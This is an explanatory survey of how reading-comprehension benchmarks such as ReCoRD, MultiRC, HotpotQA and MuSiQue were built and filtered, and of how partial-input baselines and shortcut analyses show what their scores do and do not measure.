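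In one fill-in-the-blank question, a character sits under a tree with buttered toast, fresh fruit and cold water, and the last sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of ____." The answer is "coffee". The passage never mentions coffee, so the reader has to know what people drink at breakfast.

More than 80% of the answers in LAMBADA occur earlier in the passage, compared with less than 15% before people filtered the passages. Selecting for words that people can guess with certainty favoured passages in which the last word refers back to someone or something already mentioned. Most items therefore test whether a model can keep track of people and things. Names make up 48% of the answers, but guessing a name is not enough, since a program that picks a random capitalised word from the passage scores only 7.3%.

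None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested got even 1% right, although one of them predicted the last word of 21.9% of ordinary passages from the same novels. This gap was partly deliberate. Before showing any passages to people, Paperno and colleagues had removed every one whose last word any of four simple language models rated as even slightly likely. They acknowledge that standard language models were bound to fail on the remaining passages.

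### Building ReCoRD

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) built *ReCoRD* in four stages, combining the news articles used by Hermann and colleagues with stricter selection. They wanted cloze questions that a system could answer only with common sense, meaning everyday knowledge that people rarely write down.

1. They gathered 170,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Of these, 148,000 came from the older collection. Because anyone could download that collection and look up the answers, they collected another 22,000 articles for the development and test items.
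2. A program split each article in two. The first few paragraphs of a news article usually summarise the event, so these became the passage, together with the bullet points. The later paragraphs give details and consequences, and they supplied the statements. The program used a sentence only if it had at least ten words, wasn't a question, shared no sequence of three words with the passage, and contained at least one name. Every name in it also had to refer to something in the passage. The program then removed one name at a time. This produced 770,000 items.
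3. They removed the items that a model could answer. The model was SAN, short for Stochastic Answer Network, one of the best reading models of the time. They divided the items into five parts, trained SAN on four parts, had it answer the fifth, and repeated this until it had answered everything. SAN was right on 68% of the items. Deleting these left 244,000.
4. They gave each remaining item to a crowd worker and kept the 122,000 that the worker answered correctly. About 100,000 of these became the training set. The other 22,000 went to a second worker, and the 20,000 that both workers got right became the development and test items.

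About 16% of the original items remained. The three-word rule blocks matches between neighbouring words, the most useful clue for Chen and colleagues' classifier. It doesn't stop a system from using single shared words or recognising a paraphrase, so Zhang and colleagues added the third stage.

The fourth stage is as important as the third. Without it, a large part of ReCoRD would have been difficult because the questions were flawed. The workers correctly answered only half of the questions that SAN got wrong. Some workers were probably careless, though Zhang and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 20%. But many of the questions must have been ambiguous, or wrong because a program had misidentified a name.

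### Choosing the most likely name

Zhang and colleagues define the task with a formula:

`e* = arg max P(Q(e) | p, M), for e in E`

Here p is the passage, and E is the set of names marked in it. Q is the statement with the gap, and Q(e) is that statement with the name e in the gap. M is the model, and P(Q(e) | p, M) is the probability it assigns to the completed statement, given the passage. The term "arg max" means the choice that gives the largest value, so e* is the name that makes the statement most probable.

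The M on the right-hand side, which stands for the model together with whatever it already knows, distinguishes ReCoRD from the CNN/Daily Mail questions. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in 1959 that a program has common sense if it can work out for itself the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. Hermann and colleagues replaced names with codes to keep such knowledge out, while ReCoRD leaves the names unchanged.

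The formula also compares the names only with one another. A model answers correctly if it ranks the right name first, even if it assigns the completed statement a low probability. The task never requires it to reject all the names.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with an article about a lawsuit over the song "Stairway to Heaven". The estate of Randy California, guitarist of the band Spirit, sued Led Zeppelin, alleging that the group took the song from Spirit's single "Taurus". A bullet point adds that the suit claims similarities between two songs. The statement to complete is that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" "sound almost identical to significant portions of '____.'"

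The model tries each marked name in the gap. "Portions of Jimmy Page" is nonsense, so the guitarist's name gets a very low probability. "Portions of Spirit" is a little better, but people don't usually compare a song with a band. For "Taurus", the reader can put together a chain:

- The Zeppelin song in the lawsuit is "Stairway to Heaven".
- The estate alleges that it came from "Taurus", so these are the two songs in the bullet point.
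- If someone claims that two songs are similar, they probably mean that parts of them sound nearly the same.

The passage never states the last step, which is the common sense the item is meant to test. But the gap is inside quotation marks, and "Taurus" is the only quoted song title in the passage that the statement hasn't already used. A system that had learned to match punctuation and answer type would get this item right without knowing anything about music or lawsuits.

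### What the sample and the scores showed

Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 development items by the reasoning they require. Common sense was necessary for 75, 10 could be answered from partial clues, 6 required combining several sentences, 6 were ambiguous, and 3 were paraphrases. A typical common-sense item describes a man who stole the keys to a Porsche and filmed himself boasting about it. The statement to complete is that ____ went to jail for four years after pleading guilty to burglary, so the reader has to connect theft with prison.

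These labels describe how a careful reader would reach the answer. As the "Taurus" example shows, a system may reach it another way, so 75% is better read as an upper limit on the share of items that require a system to use common sense.

The scores on the test items looked like strong evidence that the items were difficult. Zhang and colleagues reported all of the exact-match scores below in 2018, except BERT's.

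| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Language model without special training | 17.6% |
| Random guess among the marked names | 18.6% |
| ASReader | 29.8% |
| QANet | 36.5% |
| DocQA | 38.5% |
| SAN, retrained on ReCoRD | 39.8% |
| DocQA with ELMo | 45.4% |
| BERT (2019) | 71.3% |

People scored about 91%, twice the score of the best system of 2018. Random guessing scores fairly high for passages with about 17 marked names, probably because many of the marks are repeated mentions of the same person or place.

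The BERT result comes from Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), who included ReCoRD in *SuperGLUE*, a collection of eight language tests that also contains BoolQ and MultiRC. Within about a year, the gap between machines and people had shrunk by more than half, and by 2021 it had practically closed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes all eight SuperGLUE tests as effectively saturated, meaning that a better model had little room to score higher.

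A small part of BERT's gain, at most six of the 26 points, came from a change in the answer format. The span models of 2018 could answer with any stretch of the passage, and about 6% of their answers were not marked names. Wang and colleagues had BERT choose among the marked names, so it could not make this mistake.

Most of BERT's improvement on ReCoRD probably came from training on more text beforehand. DocQA gained seven points when Zhang and colleagues added ELMo, an earlier system that learns word meanings from large amounts of text. The gain was clearest on items that require knowledge about concepts, such as what a science-fiction film looks like. BERT had learned from far more text, mainly by filling in missing words, which is a cloze task. The quick rise in scores suggests that a model can pick up much of the common sense in ReCoRD this way, but it doesn't show that BERT reasoned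 as the labels describe.

The rise also suggests that scores were low in 2018 partly because Zhang and colleagues had removed the items that a good model of that year could answer.

### Should a model choose the questions?

Removing easy items clearly helped. Chen and colleagues found that 54 of 100 items needed only matching words or a paraphrase, compared with about 3 in 100 in ReCoRD, which was built from the same news sites. The three-word rule explains part of the drop, but SAN would have filtered out most of the paraphrases.

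Harder items also let a smaller test detect improvements. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

The filter depends only on whether SAN's answer was right, so it deleted items that SAN got by luck or sound inference as well as those it got by matching words. Bowman and Dahl object that such filtering can leave a test that no longer covers the whole task, by removing items that test skills the filtering model has already mastered. They conclude that collecting items on which a current model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test.

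Their other objection is that a filtered test rewards a new model for making different mistakes from the filtering model, as well as for making fewer. Suppose two models each answer 68 of 100 items correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second model will have correctly answered about 22 of the 32 items that the first got wrong. If those 32 items become the test, the second model scores about 69% and the first scores 0%, although they did equally well on the original 100.

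Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem. They chose SAN because it shares many components with other reading models, and they tested it again after retraining it on the filtered training items. It scored 39.8%, close to DocQA and QANet, so the filter hadn't put it at an obvious disadvantage. That is reassuring about these three models, but the retraining may have hidden the effect. Zhang and colleagues did see one possible trace of bias. QANet did better than DocQA on paraphrases, which they thought was probably because DocQA resembles SAN. Their sample had only three paraphrases, so this is hardly evidence either way.

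Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the practice directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four datasets, two on entailment and two on common-sense questions, and filtered the items with each of 18 models in turn. The filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filtering model's representation of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. Phang and colleagues trained all 18 models on unfiltered items and tested them on each filtered set, so that only the test changed.

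Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger filtering models generally made them harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gets about 33%. The choice of filtering model also changed how the models ranked. When Phang and colleagues filtered with one of the pretrained models they were testing, that model usually fell several places and never rose.

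Five crowd workers had labelled each entailment item, and they agreed less about the items that remained after filtering, especially when the filtering model was stronger. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and an accuracy score doesn't show which. Similarly, in ReCoRD, workers correctly answered only half of the questions that SAN got wrong.

Not all of this counts against filtering. When only hard items are left, scores cluster near chance, so small differences can reorder the models. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues add that items people disagree on can be useful if the models' task is to predict the distribution of people's answers.

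Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, avoid the problem by keeping models out of the process. Experts make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. An expert may try a model on a handful of edits at the start, to learn which kinds are worth the effort, but should not see the model's answers after that, because they would steer the edits towards that model's quirks.

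*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-developed defence of using models. Dynabench is a website where people write items that they hope will fool a current model, and other people check that the items are valid. Kiela and colleagues argue that worst-case performance is much more interesting than average performance if a system is to do critical work among people. Standard tests don't show the worst case. Systems that scored over 90% on ordinary entailment tests couldn't exceed 50% in the later rounds of an entailment dataset that people had written to fool models.

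Dynabench is also designed to limit bias. It collects items in rounds, each against newer models, so that one model's weaknesses don't permanently define the test. In a new round for entailment, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs together. This should reduce the bias, but Phang and colleagues point out that combining models would not stop a filter from favouring items on which people disagree.

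ReCoRD has only some of these protections. People checked every item, but Zhang and colleagues filtered once, with one model, and the test has stayed the same since. The two filters removed items that a good 2018 model could answer and items that people got wrong, so the remaining items had to be easier for people than for the models of that year. SAN answered 68% of the items correctly before the filtering and 40% afterwards. The difference between 45% for machines and 91% for people is therefore a poor estimate of how far machines lagged behind people at reading the news.

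## How can a question be made to need several sentences?

Cloze questions about the news rarely depend on more than one sentence. Chen and colleagues found that 2 CNN items in 100 required combining sentences, and Zhang and colleagues found 6 in 100 for ReCoRD. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MultiRC, a test meant to consist entirely of multi-sentence questions. There was reason to expect that machines would find it hard, because earlier systems had answered about 83% of the single-sentence questions in MCTest, a set of children's stories with multiple-choice questions, but only about 60% of the multi-sentence ones.

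### Showing people one sentence at a time

MultiRC has 871 paragraphs from seven kinds of text, including news, fiction, Wikipedia and elementary-school science books. The average paragraph has 14 sentences. Khashabi and colleagues had crowd workers turn the paragraphs into items in four steps:

1. Five workers read each paragraph and wrote three to five questions each that no single sentence could answer. They also gave the correct answer and listed the sentences a reader would need. Khashabi and colleagues dropped any question that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four.
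2. Other judgments tested whether the writers were right. Workers saw a question with just one of its listed sentences and decided whether they could answer it. At least three people judged each pair, and nobody saw two pairs from the same paragraph, since the extra sentence might have helped. If a majority found any one sentence sufficient, the question dropped out.
3. Three workers wrote as many correct and incorrect options as they could think of for each remaining question.
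4. Three workers looked for mistakes and marked every option they thought was correct. Khashabi and colleagues reviewed the item themselves if these choices conflicted with the answers from the third step.

MultiRC includes 5,825 of 9,872 candidate questions. On average, answering a question requires 2.4 sentences from the passage, often not next to each other. Each question has an average of 5.4 answer options, of which 2.6 are correct. About 28% of the questions are yes/no or true/false.

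About 3,700 questions failed the second step, although their writers had been told to write questions that need several sentences to answer. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to honest mistakes. People who have just read a whole paragraph may not notice that one of its sentences is enough to answer the question.

In an early trial of this check, the workers' judgments often differed from those of Khashabi and colleagues. Agreement improved after the researchers told workers to ignore background knowledge and encouraged them to guess the answer whenever they said one sentence was enough. Guessing probably made the workers consider whether they really knew the answer.

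Khashabi and colleagues then applied the check to MCTest, whose makers had encouraged but not required workers to write multi-sentence questions. They took about 60 questions that MCTest labels as multi-sentence and paired each with every sentence of its story. About half could be answered from one sentence. The sample is small, but the result matches what happened to MultiRC's own first drafts.

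MultiRC's check was narrower than the one on MCTest, because workers saw only the sentences that the question's writer had listed. If another sentence in the paragraph also contained the answer, the check would miss it.

A question can need two sentences and still be easy. Suppose a paragraph introduces a painter and continues, "He moved to Leeds in 1910." The question "Where did the painter move?" needs both sentences because the second doesn't identify "he", but the reader only has to connect a pronoun with a noun. In a sample of 60 MultiRC questions, a large share required this kind of link between two expressions for the same person, thing or event. Others required the reader to follow causes, count, or work out when and where things happened.

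### Judging every option separately

If exactly one option is correct, a system can find it by rejecting the others, or by choosing the most plausible of several options it doesn't understand. Khashabi and colleagues object that this changes the task from finding a correct answer to finding the most likely one. ReCoRD has the same weakness, since a system only has to rank the right name above the other names.

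In MultiRC, the number of correct options varies and the system isn't told how many, so rejecting four of five options doesn't show that the fifth is correct. The system has to decide whether the paragraph supports each option. Searching the paragraph for an option's exact words helps little, because 35% of correct options and 26% of incorrect ones appear there word for word.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. The first can't come because she is sick, and others are unsure, but all five show up on the day. The question is "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" No sentence mentions a recovery, so the reader has to connect the friend being sick with her later coming to the party, and assume that a guest at a party is no longer sick.

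The table shows the item's five options and how two imaginary systems mark them. The cautious system misses one correct option, and the other marks every option as true.

| Option | Answer key | Cautious system | "All true" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, she recovered | True | True | True |
| No | False | False | True |
| Yes | True | True | True |
| No, she didn't recover | False | False | True |
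| Yes, she was at Susan's party | True | False | True |
| Precision | | 2/2 | 3/5 |
| Recall | | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| F1 | | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Exact match | | 0 | 0 |

Elimination still works on this item. "Yes" and "No" can't both be true, so a system that has rejected "No" can accept "Yes" without reading further. Judging each option separately prevents elimination only when the options don't exclude one another, so it doesn't help with many of the yes/no questions.

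### Why the two scores differ so much

F1 for MultiRC combines precision and recall over the answer options from all the test's questions. Exact match counts a question as correct only if the system judged all its options correctly.

A system that marks every option true finds all the correct ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of options that are correct, *p*, and its F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 61.1 on the SuperGLUE test items for a baseline that always gives the same judgment. Marking everything true would give that score if 44% of the options were correct, since 0.88 ÷ 1.44 = 0.611. The baseline's exact match was 0.3%, because hardly any question has only correct options.

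Another baseline averaged the meanings of the words in the text and ignored their order. It had an F1 of 0.0 and an exact match of 0.4%, about what a system would get by marking every answer false. The two baselines show equally little understanding of the text, but their F1 scores are 61 points apart. An F1 score on MultiRC should therefore be compared with 61, not with zero or with the score from random guessing.

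| System | F1 over all options | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each option (2018) | 47.6 | |
| Search for the best-matching sentence (2018) | 53.9 | |
| Word-overlap classifier (2018) | 63.5 | |
| Every option true (2019) | 61.1 | 0.3 |
| BERT (2019) | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| People | 81.8 | 51.9 |

The word-overlap classifier learned from the lengths of the texts and the words they shared. Its F1 of 63.5 was only a point or so better than marking every option true would have earned. Khashabi and colleagues didn't report the score for marking everything true, but the coin toss's F1 of 47.6 implies that about 45% of the options in their test items were correct, which would put that score at about 62. This is good evidence that shared words alone aren't enough to answer MultiRC's questions.

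BERT beat the "all true" baseline by 9 points on F1 and by almost 24 on exact match. A system that judged each option correctly three times in four, with unrelated mistakes, would get every option right on about 24% of five-option questions (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24), so the larger gap doesn't mean that BERT understood a quarter of the questions thoroughly. Exact match is useful because blind strategies score almost zero on it, but even a few mistakes lower it steeply.

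### Questions that link documents

Other researchers tried to write questions that require several steps of reasoning by putting the necessary facts in separate documents. Researchers call these multi-hop questions because the reader has to jump from one fact to the next.

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, made WikiHop with a program. The program started from Wikidata, a database of facts such as "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India", and hid the last part. It discarded the fact if the Wikipedia article about the gardens gave the answer. Otherwise, it followed links from that article, through at most three documents, to the answer and other candidates of the same type. The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The Mumbai article mentions India, and the Arabian Sea article also mentions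 Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. A system receives the opening paragraphs of all these articles in random order and chooses among the countries.

This procedure created a shortcut. If the article on London was among the documents, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A program that chose answers only by which documents they tended to appear with was right 74.6% of the time. Welbl and colleagues removed the items with the most common pairings of document and answer. This cut the training set from about 528,000 items to 44,000 and lowered the program's accuracy to 36.7%.

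Welbl and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether the answers followed from several documents. Among the items whose answer followed or was likely, 44% needed only one document. One such item asked for the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The program had linked him to Poland through the article about his birthplace, but his own article already described him as a Polish footballer. The researchers therefore made a smaller test set of items for which most workers agreed that the answer followed and that it took several documents.

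For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues chose pairs of paragraphs by following links between Wikipedia articles and had people write the questions. Three quarters of the pairs were meant for "bridge" questions, in which the reader must identify someone or something in one paragraph to find the answer in the other. One example is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" A paragraph about the basketball tournament names Buddy Hield, and a paragraph about Hield gives his team, the Sacramento Kings. The rest of the pairs were for questions that compare two things.

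In the most widely used version of the test, the system gets these two paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs, which a search program picked because they share words with the question. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of the development and test questions and judged that about 6 could be answered from one paragraph.

### Finding the answer without making the link

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested whether the links were necessary. They built two models that scored each sentence against the question separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. Neither model could use one sentence to interpret another. The table shows how often each model picked a sentence that contained the answer. It includes SQuAD, where few questions need several steps, for comparison.

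| | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Simple model | 60.9% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Stronger model | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

A question written to need two sentences can sometimes be answered from one. For example, a HotpotQA question asks for the city where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The reader is meant to connect the family to the Oberoi Group, then find that the group is based in Delhi. But one sentence describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". That sentence shares so many words with the question that a system can answer from it alone, without learning how the family and the group are related.

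Picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, because a sentence may contain several names. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their figures may therefore overstate what such a model could do on HotpotQA. WikiHop questions could also often be answered without the passages. A model that saw only the question and the candidate answers scored 59.7%, not far below the 64.8% of the best published system they compared it with.

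Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) required full answers in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their version of BERT separately read each of the ten paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question, proposed an answer from each, and kept the one from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain an answer. It reached an F1 of 67.1, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8.

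People given bridge questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing still reached an F1 of 82, compared with 87 for people given all ten paragraphs, so people could use the shortcuts too.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because of weak distractors. For example, one asked for the former name of an animal that a nature reserve was founded to protect, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. Of the rest, 26 contained more information than a reader needed to find the answer, 8 asked for a fact that one sentence stated outright, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

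This estimate is very different from Yang and colleagues' 6 in 100, partly because the two groups judged different things. Yang and colleagues sorted questions by the reasoning that links the two original paragraphs. Min and colleagues looked at how little reasoning a reader could use to answer, given the distractors supplied. The distractors hardly affect the intended reasoning, but they determine whether a reader can reach the answer another way.

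Comparison questions were harder for the one-paragraph model. On those that clearly required two facts, such as which of two writers was born first, it did little better than chance.

Using harder distractors did not make the questions require two steps. When Min and colleagues gave their model the paragraphs that misled it most, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on items with distractors of the same kind, its F1 rose to 60.1, which suggests that the drop came largely from the kind of distractors it had been trained on.

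### How much do models connect?

These results show that a system can do well on HotpotQA without connecting facts, but not whether any particular system does, since a system that makes the intended link would get the same items right. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to estimate how much any given model relies on answering without connecting facts.

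Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. The answer depends on two facts, that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. Trivedi and colleagues run the model twice, removing a different one of these facts each time, and keep whichever answer the model is more confident about. If that answer is "India", the model didn't need both facts at once. They call answering this way disconnected reasoning. Here, a model could do it by looking for the only country in the text that became independent.

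The language model XLNet had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. By this estimate, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, about the same as for a much simpler model from 2018. On a stricter score, which also required finding the right paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler model, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts. Much of the apparent progress in multi-step reasoning therefore came from models getting better at answering the questions without connecting facts.

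The estimate can be too harsh on a model with good general knowledge. A model that learned in training when the Cold War began can answer "India" without that paragraph, and the method counts this as disconnected even though the model combined the date with a fact in the text. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which matters more for current models because they have much more general knowledge than XLNet.

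A redesigned HotpotQA test pairs each question with three versions of the text, one with both necessary paragraphs and two that are each missing one. The model must decide whether each text is enough to answer the question, and it gets no credit unless all three decisions are right. A model trained to answer without connecting facts had an F1 of 59.8 on the original answers and 40.7 on the redesigned test. The change also helps models with background knowledge, since connecting the facts makes it easier to notice that one is missing.

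Trivedi and colleagues didn't try this on MultiRC. Its sentences form a continuous text, so deleting one could leave a visible gap that gives the answer away. They suggest carefully replacing the sentence instead.

### Building a question from its steps

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, start from a simple calculation. If a system gets each step of a question right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *k* steps right with probability *p* to the power *k*. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier ones, with probability *r*. With *p* at 0.8 and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 41% of the time, so skipping to the last step works better if *r* is 0.5. This advantage grows with each added step, so longer questions don't help unless *r* is small.

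Trivedi and colleagues built multi-step questions from single-step questions in five existing datasets, joining two when the answer to one was a name in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Crowd workers merged the pair into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Before merging any questions, Trivedi and colleagues used a program to hide the linking name in each follow-up question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ____?", and had two trained models try to answer it from the paragraphs. They discarded the follow-up question if the models came close to the right answer, which left only 26.5% of the follow-up questions. They also discarded opening questions that models could largely answer without any text.

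MuSiQue chained the pairs of single-step questions that passed its filters into 24,814 questions of two to four steps, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from paragraphs that answered other single-step questions, so a system couldn't recognise the useful paragraphs by their style. The development and test items reused no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training items.

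The result was much harder for a model that could use only one paragraph:

| Test | F1 of the one-paragraph model | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 84.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 60.1 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 78.0 |

When Trivedi and colleagues skipped the check with the hidden name, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2. When they split the items randomly between training and testing, it scored 85.1, so remembering overlapping training items raised the score more than weak questions did.

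Some questions in 2WikiMultihopQA are worded to hide the steps needed to answer them. According to *ConRAG* (2026), a program applied rules such as "the father of someone's father is their paternal grandfather", so a question can ask about the grandfather without mentioning the father. *QASC* (2019) similarly uses questions that can't easily be split into the two facts that answer them. Hidden steps make it harder to plan the search, but they don't stop a system from skipping steps, as the 60.1 for 2WikiMultihopQA shows.

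The scores for longer MuSiQue questions suggest which models worked through the steps. A model that explicitly split each question into parts and answered them in turn had an F1 of 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions, which is the kind of decline the calculation above predicts. A model that went directly from question to answer stayed around 42 regardless of the number of steps, which is hard to explain if it was performing all of them.

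MuSiQue, like ReCoRD, uses models to filter its questions, so it raises the same worry that the filter keeps questions that are hard only for models of one design. Trivedi and colleagues tried an older kind of network that differed from their filtering models. It scored only 13.6, so the questions were not hard just for the filtering models' design.

They also made a stricter version in which every question is paired with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A system earns credit only if it identifies which of the two is answerable. The one-paragraph model's F1 on the test items fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best model in the comparison fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

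### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Researchers still use these tests. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) treats HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue as the three standard ones and describes MuSiQue as generally considered the hardest. Current models are far stronger than those in the experiments above, but they may already remember one or more of the facts, a shortcut that was less important in 2018. *RECON* (2026) counters this by testing three language models on all 1,604 draft questions without the text and removing every question that at least two answered correctly.

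A correct final answer is still weak evidence that a model carried out the steps leading to it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) scores models on MuSiQue by exact match on the final answer alone. *Omanic* (2026) criticises this practice and offers 967 four-step questions with an answer marked for each step, so that scorers can see where a model went wrong. MuSiQue also supplies intermediate answers, so its users could score each step too. *BRIDGE* (2026) applies step-by-step scoring to long scientific papers, where the necessary facts may be spread across the text, a table and a figure.

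## How much can a system score without reading the passage?

Trivedi and colleagues filtered MuSiQue partly by removing opening questions that models could largely answer without any text. Researchers apply the same idea to finished tests with a partial-input baseline, which is the score of a system that sees only the question or only the passage. That system cannot combine the two, so any score above blind guessing must come from something else.

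A question-only system asked "Did Ines sell any pears?" is not given the story, but it may have learned from thousands of training items that questions containing "any" tend to have the answer "no". A passage-only system is given the story without the question. If most questions about stories ask for the main character, it can often be right by always naming that character, here "Ines".

### Making a question-only or passage-only test

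Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose the part of the item to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items.
4. Test it on the cut-down test items.

The third step matters because a model that trained on complete items may never have picked up the patterns in the questions alone.

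Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, had to adapt the procedure because some of their models could only choose answers from a passage. For the question-only version, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage and its correct answer but attached a random question. They did this with five popular tests. The table shows accuracy on three of them and F1 on SQuAD.

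| Test | Complete items | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Each Who-did-What question is the first sentence of a news article with a person's name removed, and the passage is another article about the same event. Questions have 3.5 candidates on average, so a guess is right about 30% of the time. A model given only the passage scored 52.2%, although the dataset excludes questions that a program could answer by picking the first or most frequent name. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models memorised facts about particular people. The CNN items prevent this by replacing names with codes, and a model given only the passage scored 38.3% on them. Much of that score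 could come from choosing the most frequent code, which is the correct answer to 30.5% of the CNN items.

The fifth test was bAbI, which has 20 sets of short stories and questions that a program generated from templates, using about 150 different words. A memory network that saw only the passage got more than 50% right on 14 of the 20 sets, and it got every answer right on one of them. On another set, the score was 91% with only the question and 93% with both the passage and the question.

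Some of the other bAbI scores are less informative than they seem. Several sets consist of yes/no questions, where guessing earns about 50%. On one set, the network scored 60% when given only the passage but 39% when given complete items. This suggests that it had learned the task badly, and a partial-input baseline can match a weak model without doing well itself.

The same caution applies to a well-known conclusion about the Children's Book Test. Kaushik and Lipton found that a memory network chose the right name 22.8% of the time when it had only the last of the passage's 20 sentences, and 22.6% when it had all 20. They concluded that for some models the last sentence is enough for comparable accuracy. But a guess among ten candidates is right 10% of the time, so this network got little from the story in either case. On common nouns, its accuracy fell from 31.6% with the full passage to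 24.8% with only the last sentence. The better model in the table gained 24 points on names when it had the passage, and the people Hill and colleagues tested gained 30.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who publishes a test or a new model report these baselines. They worry that a paper introducing a dataset may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out unflattering results.

### Yes/no questions and hand-written rules

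Clark and colleagues tested BERT on BoolQ with only part of the input. On the development items, it scored 64.5% from the question alone and 66.7% from the passage alone, against a majority baseline of 62.2%. With both, it averaged 76.9%. The question alone helped very little, as one would hope, since the people who wrote the questions didn't know the answers. The passage alone helped a little more, giving about 30% of the gain over the baseline that BERT made with both. Clark and colleagues suggest that plainly factual passages, such as the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, may be paired with "yes" answers more often.

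The questions alone reveal much more about the answers in DaNetQA, a Russian counterpart of BoolQ. DaNetQA is the yes/no test in Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine language tests modelled on SuperGLUE. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021) searched the training items by hand for patterns and wrote simple if-then rules, with no machine learning in the final system. Nearly all the DaNetQA rules use only the question. For example, one rule answers "no" to any question that opens with the Russian for "is it true", which was right for 89% of such questions in the validation set. Every validation question that opened with the Russian for "does it belong to" had the answer "no".

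| Test | Similar English test | Rules | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaNetQA (accuracy) | BoolQ | 64.2 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| MuSeRC (exact match) | MultiRC | 23.7 | 81.9 | 42.0 |
| RuCoS (exact match) | ReCoRD | 25.7 | 92.4 | 89.0 |

On DaNetQA, always giving the more common answer scores 50.3%. The rules scored 14 points higher while using almost nothing from the passages. Averaged over all nine tests, the rules scored 46.8, close to a Russian version of BERT, while the best system scored 67.9 and people scored 81.1. Iazykova and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that large models also get much of their score from patterns like those the rules use.

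That may be true of the models that scored about as well as the rules. It can't explain the best result on DaNetQA, which is 27 points higher, unless that model found far better patterns than people could. On RuCoS, the rules scored only one point above the trivial baselines, and Iazykova and colleagues accept that the large models must have learned something about Russian to do so well there.

### What a low score leaves open

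The scores of 4.0 and 14.8 have a simpler explanation than Kaushik and Lipton's, which was that SQuAD was unusually well designed. Crowd workers wrote several questions about each SQuAD paragraph, so a system that sees only the paragraph can't tell which answer to give, and a system that sees only the question has just random words to copy from. Both baselines would fail even if a program could answer every question by finding the sentence that shares the most words with it.

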